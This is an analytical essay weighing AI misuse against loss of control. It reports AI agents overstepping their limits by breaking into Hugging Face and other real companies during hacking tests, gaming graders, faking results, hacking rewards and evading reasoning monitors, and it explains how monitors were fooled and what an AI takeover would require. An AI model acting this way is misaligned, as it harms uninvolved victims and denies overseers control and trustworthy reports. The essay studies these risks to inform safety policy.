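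One answer is to find out who the user is. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biomedical research, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Filtering individual requests is not enough to stop persistent users. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but by then it had built simulation software that works without Claude.

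Restrictions on chatbots also don't cover the specialized biological models, which developers often release without basic safety checks, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Safeguards probably slow most attackers and stop careless ones, but they are much less likely to stop a well-funded group that can combine several models.

### The first major attack as a test

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center tried to make the debate easier to settle by publishing nine testable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI to cause cyber, biological or chemical harm (*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, 2026). Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told Pazzanese (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026) that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use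 similar thresholds.

Casper expects the harm to come through one of the routes that companies and governments already test for, which are mainly biological, chemical and cyber. He also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

His expectation about the model is hard to disprove, because after a successful attack with a closed model, almost anyone would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. Predicting whether attackers will use an open-weight or a closed model would be a sharper test, because the two need different policies. If the first major attack involved an open-weight model, better monitoring by Anthropic or OpenAI would not have prevented it.

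The expectation about the route is easier to test, and it might prove wrong. Most terrorists who are known to have used AI wanted help with conventional weapons, and a bomb can kill 50 people. After such a bombing, investigators would have to decide whether AI had enabled the attack or the bomber had merely consulted a chatbot. Boko Haram was killing people in large numbers long before it had AI, so it would be hard to work out how many deaths to attribute to AI.

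A major attack in this sense would also be far smaller than a catastrophe. The Delphi threshold for a catastrophe is 20,000 times higher in deaths and 100 times higher in money. If someone used AI's help to kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, everyone should raise their estimate of the larger risk, because an attacker would have combined that help with materials and intent. The attack would not show that a pandemic was close, since a chemical weapon doesn't spread from person to person.

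### What a quiet record can show

Past cyberattacks are a reasonable guide to future ones. They happen so often that a change in their number or cost shows up within months, and AI has clearly already made serious intrusions faster and possible for more people. A $100 billion attack would be unprecedented, but it would be a much larger version of a familiar kind of attack.

Experience is a very poor guide to the risk of engineered pandemics. If an observer initially finds the experts' two figures, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, equally believable, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to make the lower figure ten times as believable as the higher one. No AI-assisted epidemic had occurred up to December 2026, which was the likely outcome under either figure.

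Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the main weakness of current risk analysis is that analysts can't name all the large-scale harms AI might cause, let alone give them probabilities. This applies to both misuse and loss of control, so it doesn't favor either in the ranking, but it is a reason not to assume that the two or three attacks usually discussed are the only dangers.

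Experiments could reduce the uncertainty about biology much sooner than waiting would. If about 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would also have to use current models and preferably include some participants with laboratory experience.

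## Whether developers can keep capable AI systems under control

Some of the best evidence from 2026 about loss of control comes from tests that went wrong. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into outside organizations. Skeptics had argued that AI systems were far from being able to do such things, or that competent developers would prevent them. The incidents weaken the first argument. Whether they also weaken the second depends on why the agents acted this way and why people took so long to stop them.

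### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model never intended for release, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

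OpenAI's technical report says the company wanted to measure the most these models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and left out the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain its commercial agents. Safety depended on the test environment, which was supposed to have no connection to the internet. But the agents could get software packages through an internal service, and they used flaws in that service to get out of the environment.

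| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on the internal service, and some reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service | After a security alert, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
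| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| July 19–20 | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, connected the two cases and stopped the test |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

The attack on Hugging Face began with passwords that users had accidentally left exposed online. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands on a Hugging Face server, the agents had administrator access to several groups of the company's computers. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

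Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took another three days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then 12 days had passed since the agents reached the internet.

### Warnings before the attack

Early warning is a large part of the case that people can keep control of AI, but OpenAI had at least three warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. After the July 5 warning, staff found the intrusion, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not realize how much the agents were communicating with each other. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

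Closing the first message board had not removed the tendency to use one. The research model had trained in the weeks when agents were leaving each other messages, and OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised cooperation.

OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' network access and expanded its AI monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. When a monitor raises a serious alarm, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

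OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff received an alert on June 27, linked it to the right test and let the test continue. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the new monitors.

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards might also have helped a great deal. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its commercial agents cut their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than 100-fold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven at most would have remained. They could have helped each other far less, but a single agent found both working passwords and the first way in.

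### What the agents knew and wanted

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them all isolated from each other. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to spend six days on its premises studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions.

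The cheating began with tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for a way to cheat and found others doing the same.

Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed there was another grader that would read their records and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified flaw. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool this grader.

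OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to find the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most were more interested in learning how the grading worked. The two aims overlapped. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Some had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful for the group.

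The agents often knew that nobody had authorized the attack. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Agents occasionally showed restraint. One recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's computers but kept using the stolen access.

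Surprisingly, some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments whose results might help others cheat. Agents with plenty of time left recruited those that were nearly finished, and sometimes pressured them to keep their promises.

These findings have unusual limits. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some had lied. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say they noted in the report any removal important to their conclusions.

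### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. At the end of July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations while looking for flags in fictional ones. The models ran without their usual hacking safeguards. Anthropic and its testing partner had left the internet connection open by mistake, although the instructions said the models had no internet access, so the models had not escaped from anything.

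Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the date as 2026.

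In July, Anthropic said these cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that nothing was real. In September it largely abandoned that explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers changed some of the evidence and restarted the models partway through the incidents.

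When Mythos 5 saw clearer evidence that the internet was real, it was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize a real system than the original was. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

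Anthropic had originally cited the fact that the research model stopped the attack as a reason for cautious optimism. This also looked less impressive after repeated runs, because the model continued the attack in most of them.

In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first review had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that even the April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that there was no sign the company's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic did find the cases itself, but only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

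Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which has agreed to let METR investigate with access to employees and a wide range of records. That would be a much better check than the one METR published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report.

### Bad containment or bad behavior

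People who think developers can keep control tend to see these incidents as failures of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI case was mainly a containment problem and that the same lessons apply to Anthropic's. LeCun likewise blamed badly designed test environments. The companies had asked the models to hack, had removed safeguards that would probably have stopped them, and could still trace the activity and shut it down afterwards. In all the cases the companies have described in detail, the models were trying to complete a task that someone had given them.

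But being given a task does not permit an agent to do whatever might help with it. ExploitGym's instructions allowed one method, and the agents understood this, since they spent days trying to hide that they had used another. The victims were outsiders who had not consented. Anthropic's reversal also matters, because a company has good reason to prefer the explanation that a contractor left a connection open.

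In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a misconfigured connection cannot explain those actions. Agents have also caused trouble without breaking into companies. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form after being told not to (Cross, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, 2026).

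The two explanations are compatible. A properly sealed environment would have protected Hugging Face, but it was needed only because the agents would attack an outsider given the chance. It is unclear whether containment can improve as fast as the models do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will be enough.

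OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents all at once. That combination may be rare, but agents have shown the underlying behavior many times. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

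### What training rewards

OpenAI's own investigation gives another reason to doubt that the incident was a fluke. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating if the cheating produces a good score, a problem called reward hacking. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time from there. The reward it received made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the incident and found that cheating and unauthorized probing of computer systems had both increased as training went on.

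That is a correlation, and training changes many things about a model at once. Two experiments give better evidence that reward itself is part of the cause.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. The result comes from one run of an older model, and safety training might have changed it. But it shows that reinforcement learning can make a model put its score ahead of what people want, as the ExploitGym agents did.

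Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated companies and tried to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

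This gives some support to the view that developers can prevent loss of control, because it identifies a problem they can fix. But fixing it takes a lot of work. Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks. Its automated checks had flagged some of these tasks earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, so even a perfect set of tasks might not be enough.

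### Tests that models recognize

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the company's new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, but extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions.

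Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the document that OpenAI published with the models, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. This makes the model's good test results harder to trust.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half its tests, the measured rate will be 1%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognizes 90% of its tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, which looks like a fivefold improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra may behave better, but a lower measured rate is weaker evidence of this when the model has also become better at recognizing tests.

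Simulations can also overstate how often a model would do real harm. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and in some cases they might have stopped if the victims had been real. But Mythos 5 had also said its surroundings were simulated when it was on the real internet, so a model's statement that nothing is real does little to excuse its actions.

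One answer is to rely less on staged tests and more on watching what models do in real work, which is the purpose of OpenAI's expanded monitoring. But in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic found a related weakness that involved no deliberate evasion. When it ran one of its new monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to misclassify the attack as a simulation. Anthropic's separate system for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

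### From an incident to a catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. To cause one, an AI system would probably have to keep operating without its developer's help, obtain money and computing power, hide what it was doing and withstand attempts to stop it. Christiano's takeover scenario, which starts from something like the Hugging Face break-in, requires all of these abilities. Models have shown parts of some of these abilities.

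Persistence is the most developed capability. The ExploitGym agents worked for days, saved notes they could recover if their computers reset, and handed unfinished projects to other agents. They also left material that remained after their runs ended. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator control of the internal service.

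But the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers. The agents sent commands from there to other companies' machines, so they could do nothing more once OpenAI ended their runs. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself to outside computers in any of the three cases it first reported. A model that had copied itself to computers its developer did not control would be a far more serious problem, because the developer could no longer switch it off.

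To run outside its developer's control, a model would need resources, and models have obtained only modest ones. OpenAI's agents used leaked passwords and took over a small amount of another organization's rented computing. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It tried other people's payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency, failed, and found a free email service instead. This was a real attempt to acquire resources for a task, but paying for enough specialized chips to run a frontier model would take far more money.

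The evidence on concealment is more worrying. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they studied contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the examples they found were small trials, and the agents meant to deceive the automatic grader, not people. The agents also discussed their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read. Still, one agent that tried to change Hugging Face's private code gave the change a harmless-looking description, which could have misled the people who maintained the code. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its own cases.

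METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise inside Anthropic in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, which suggests why open reasoning matters so much. METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. That protection will weaken if models learn to plan without revealing their plans, and the GPT-6.2 Astra results are a small step in that direction.

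AI models have resisted shutdown in simulations, such as the tests in which Anthropic models threatened blackmail, but the accounts of these real incidents do not describe such resistance. Some of the ExploitGym agents agreed to experiments that could end their own runs. OpenAI stopped the test on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down the whole family of research models. It then found one more version still running on July 29. Nothing suggests that the model had hidden this version, but a system trying to avoid shutdown could have used the nine days after the test was stopped to do so.

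The attack on Hugging Face was also a poor test of whether the agents would resist, because OpenAI did not try to stop them during it. Early on July 12, a large share of them, including all the main organizers, stopped running at almost the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but could not identify it.

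## Whether the two dangers can be separated, and whether attention to one costs the other

An AI agent that can break into a company's network is useful to a criminal, but it may also break in when nobody has asked it to, as the attack on Hugging Face showed in July 2026. People who hold the fourth position think ranking misuse against loss of control is misleading because both dangers have the same causes. Skill at hacking, planning and deception makes AI more useful to attackers and harder to control. Competition pushes companies to release models before making them safe against either danger.

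The two dangers overlap more as AI systems act more independently. Ngo (2024) argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that misusing an agent will basically mean telling it to go and do something harmful, after which it will behave much like an agent that chose the harmful goal itself. Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Defenders mostly don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

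Much of the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring what users ask for uses many of the same tools as monitoring what models do. If an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a model, or a model waits for the right moment to change its behavior, researchers have to find the rare input that sets off the change.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that most of the extinction risk from AI is structural, and blames incentives. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Krueger thinks neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes a company that knowingly cuts corners, because "misuse" suggests a villain and "accident" suggests that nobody could have known. DeepMind's safety plan sets structural risk aside.

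But two dangers can share a cause and still differ in timing. Smoking causes both heart attacks and lung cancer, and a doctor can sensibly ask which is likely to come first. The defenses also differ, since the threat of prison may stop a criminal but won't stop a model. In a comment on Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends distinguishing an AI that kills everyone because the people who switched it on wanted it to from one that does so against their wishes. He says that without this distinction, newcomers keep assuming that every warning is about villains.

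### Three mixed cases

Byrnes's distinction works for most scenarios, but some important ones fit both categories. If someone releases an AI system to do harm, and it spreads across the internet and nobody can stop it, that is both misuse and loss of control. In another comment on the post, Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote MIRI's essay on superintelligence, suggests that if someone tries to become a dictator with AI but fails to align it, the result should count as an accident, because it doesn't matter what people wanted from an AI that won't do it.

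A stolen model is harder to classify. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a thief who has the weights is effectively in the position of the model's designers and can retrain it to serve other goals. If the copy obeys the thief and helps make a pathogen, that is ordinary misuse. But if the thief removes the safeguards and the copy then acts against the thief's wishes too, the theft has led to loss of control.

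In the third case, a small group uses obedient AI to seize power. Amodei imagines an automated drone army that carries out unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse. This is misuse, because the AI does what its operators want. But for everyone else the result could be much like an AI takeover, because they could no longer correct or switch off the systems used to rule them.

The rule for classifying cases that involve both dangers can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary misuse and ordinary loss of control each account for 5 percentage points of catastrophic risk. Suppose also that unstoppable releases and stolen models that escape the thief add 1 point each, and that seizures of power add 3.

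| A case counts as misuse if | Mixed cases that count as misuse | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's deliberate wrongdoing started it | All three | 10 points | 5 points |
| The AI obeyed the person running it | Seizure of power only | 8 points | 7 points |
| Other people could still stop the AI | None | 5 points | 10 points |

Real estimates move in the same way. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin counts as misuse any existential catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions, including wars, permanent dictatorships and social decay. The analysis builds on a survey by Clarke and colleagues, in which the medians for war and misuse add up to about 20%. Martin also counts the survey's "something else" category as misuse, which doubles the total to about 40%, compared with 50% for loss of control.

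One remedy is to stop forcing each case into a single category, as Chin does by recording intent and actor separately. The Delphi study instead gave power centralization and "dangerous capabilities" their own categories, so its comparison of weapons with misalignment omitted some of the most serious mixed cases.

### Losing influence without an attacker

Some routes to disaster involve neither deliberate misuse nor an AI that rebels against human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Even brutal governments have needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers.

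If AI does most of the work, the need for human labor disappears. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to competitors that let AI decide. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say. People might vote to protect their position, but the companies that gain from AI can spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

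The scenario is structural in the sense used by Krueger, who is one of the paper's authors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would call it passive loss of control. It is not misuse, because nobody has to intend the harm, and each AI system might do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

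Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They describe feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it, as though societies wouldn't notice the danger or fight back. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, and Amodei's June essay already mentions public hostility to data centers and a backlash against unregulated AI. But Kulveit and colleagues do expect people to resist, and claim that resistance will get harder as people lose economic power. Jedlička isn't especially comforted by the prospect of resistance either, since the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

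Gradual disempowerment also makes it harder to say which danger is nearer. People might take decades to lose their influence completely, but they could lose the ability to reverse this much earlier, without any event to mark the date.

### Safeguards that work against both dangers

A government can act before settling these questions, because several measures reduce both dangers, most clearly securing model weights. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends this to keep reckless people from stealing and running unsafe AI, and the same security keeps models from deliberate attackers. It should also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of its developer's computers. But it doesn't stop people who already have authorized access, such as a company's leaders or a government that wants to seize power.

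Only some tests help assess both dangers. A test of hacking skill does, because both criminals and uncontrolled agents would use that skill. A trial of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory provides little evidence about whether the model would deceive its developer. Incident reports can more easily cover both dangers, since investigators often learn only later whether a person or a model was responsible.

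Screening DNA orders is mainly a defense against human attackers. It could also obstruct an AI system that tried to obtain a pathogen, but it wouldn't prevent one from taking over computer networks.

Alignment research has the opposite limitation, because a model that reliably obeys its user also obeys a malicious one. Developers try to avoid this by training models to be harmless as well as helpful and honest, so that they refuse dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that these aims can conflict. If someone trains the refusals away, the model is still helpful, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than if it had never been trained to help. When Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional AI, in which a model learns from an AI's feedback instead of people's, they acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

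Whether alignment also protects against misuse depends on whom the AI is aligned with. No user could turn an AI against other people if it served the interests of everyone it could affect, but better alignment with the operator alone makes a dictator's plan more workable. Partly successful alignment could produce the worst combination, a system that obeys well enough to help with one catastrophic attack but not well enough to rule out an AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment needs support from good governance and from methods that limit what a model can do regardless of its goals.

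### Anthropic's June 2026 proposal

The most detailed attempt to cover both dangers in one law comes from a company that the law would regulate. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company released alongside Amodei's June essay, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would have to:

- test their most capable models for all four risks and publish summaries of the results
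- publish an overall risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it
- protect model weights against outsiders and insiders
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days

The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Reportable incidents would include the theft of weights, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The agents' attack on Hugging Face a month later injured nobody and might not have been reportable.

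These developer rules treat the dangers fairly evenly, but the second half of the framework recommends far more measures against misuse. To help society withstand attacks, it lists 13 biological measures, from screening DNA orders to stockpiling respirators, and 15 for cybersecurity. For loss of control it lists only two promising directions: ways to detect and respond to AI systems outside their developers' control, and infrastructure to contain or shut them down. Anthropic admits that this agenda is "less mature". If a danger is more urgent when its defenses will take longer to build, even someone who expects misuse first has a reason to start work on loss of control now.

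The proposal applies only to companies that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company could therefore release an equally dangerous open-weight model without falling under the rules, although Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later.

The framework's four risks do not include seizure of power. Amodei addresses it separately in the essay, proposing that courts or a legal panel be able to switch off autonomous weapons and that the United States ban their domestic use. He doesn't think governments or companies can safely have full control of very capable AI. The omission therefore matters, because the framework would give a government more power over AI companies and relies on courts and limits on the agency's discretion to prevent abuse.

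A July draft of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, also combines the dangers. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident can involve a model that helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. A prosecutor would not need to decide whether misuse or loss of control was the greater danger. But gradual disempowerment could not meet this definition, because it isn't a single incident.

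### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

A common complaint is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint, saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, explain how the distraction might work. Governments can pass only so many laws, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Rules for one danger can also hinder work on another. For example, limits on open-weight models might help prevent a rogue AI but make it harder to keep AI transparent and to prevent monopolies.

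Even if attention is limited, concern about extinction might draw it from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a version of the argument in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then crowd out attention to present harms. It gives a simpler explanation for the hype, which is that ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and fear of it.

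The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they divided 10,800 people among four groups. One group read five headlines and short introductions about existential threats from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. They recruited Americans for the first and third experiments, and equal numbers of Americans and Britons for the second.

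The table compares people who read about existential threats with those who read nothing.

| What people rated | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

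The headlines made people more worried about existential threats but mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm, which all groups still considered more likely. The exception was a 0.42-point drop in worry about immediate harm in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects they were testing. The drop did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so any real distraction among those participants was probably small.

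However, reading five headlines once is very different from seeing years of news coverage. The participants were also members of the public, who could call both dangers very serious without giving anything up, while a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

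The political record is mixed. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months later, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. At Britain's AI Safety Summit days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned potential catastrophes. Neither example shows what governments would have done without the warnings.

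Closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, may get more attention than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about these harms. Work on closer harms might also reduce the larger risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does to politics and society today could make other existential threats worse.

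None of this evidence shows whether attention to loss of control takes anything away from preventing catastrophic misuse. Hoes and Gilardi compared existential threats with harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, not with engineered pandemics. Work on the two dangers probably competes most for specialists. Money spent on securing model weights helps against both, but an expert in screening DNA orders can't easily switch to studying how models evade their monitors.
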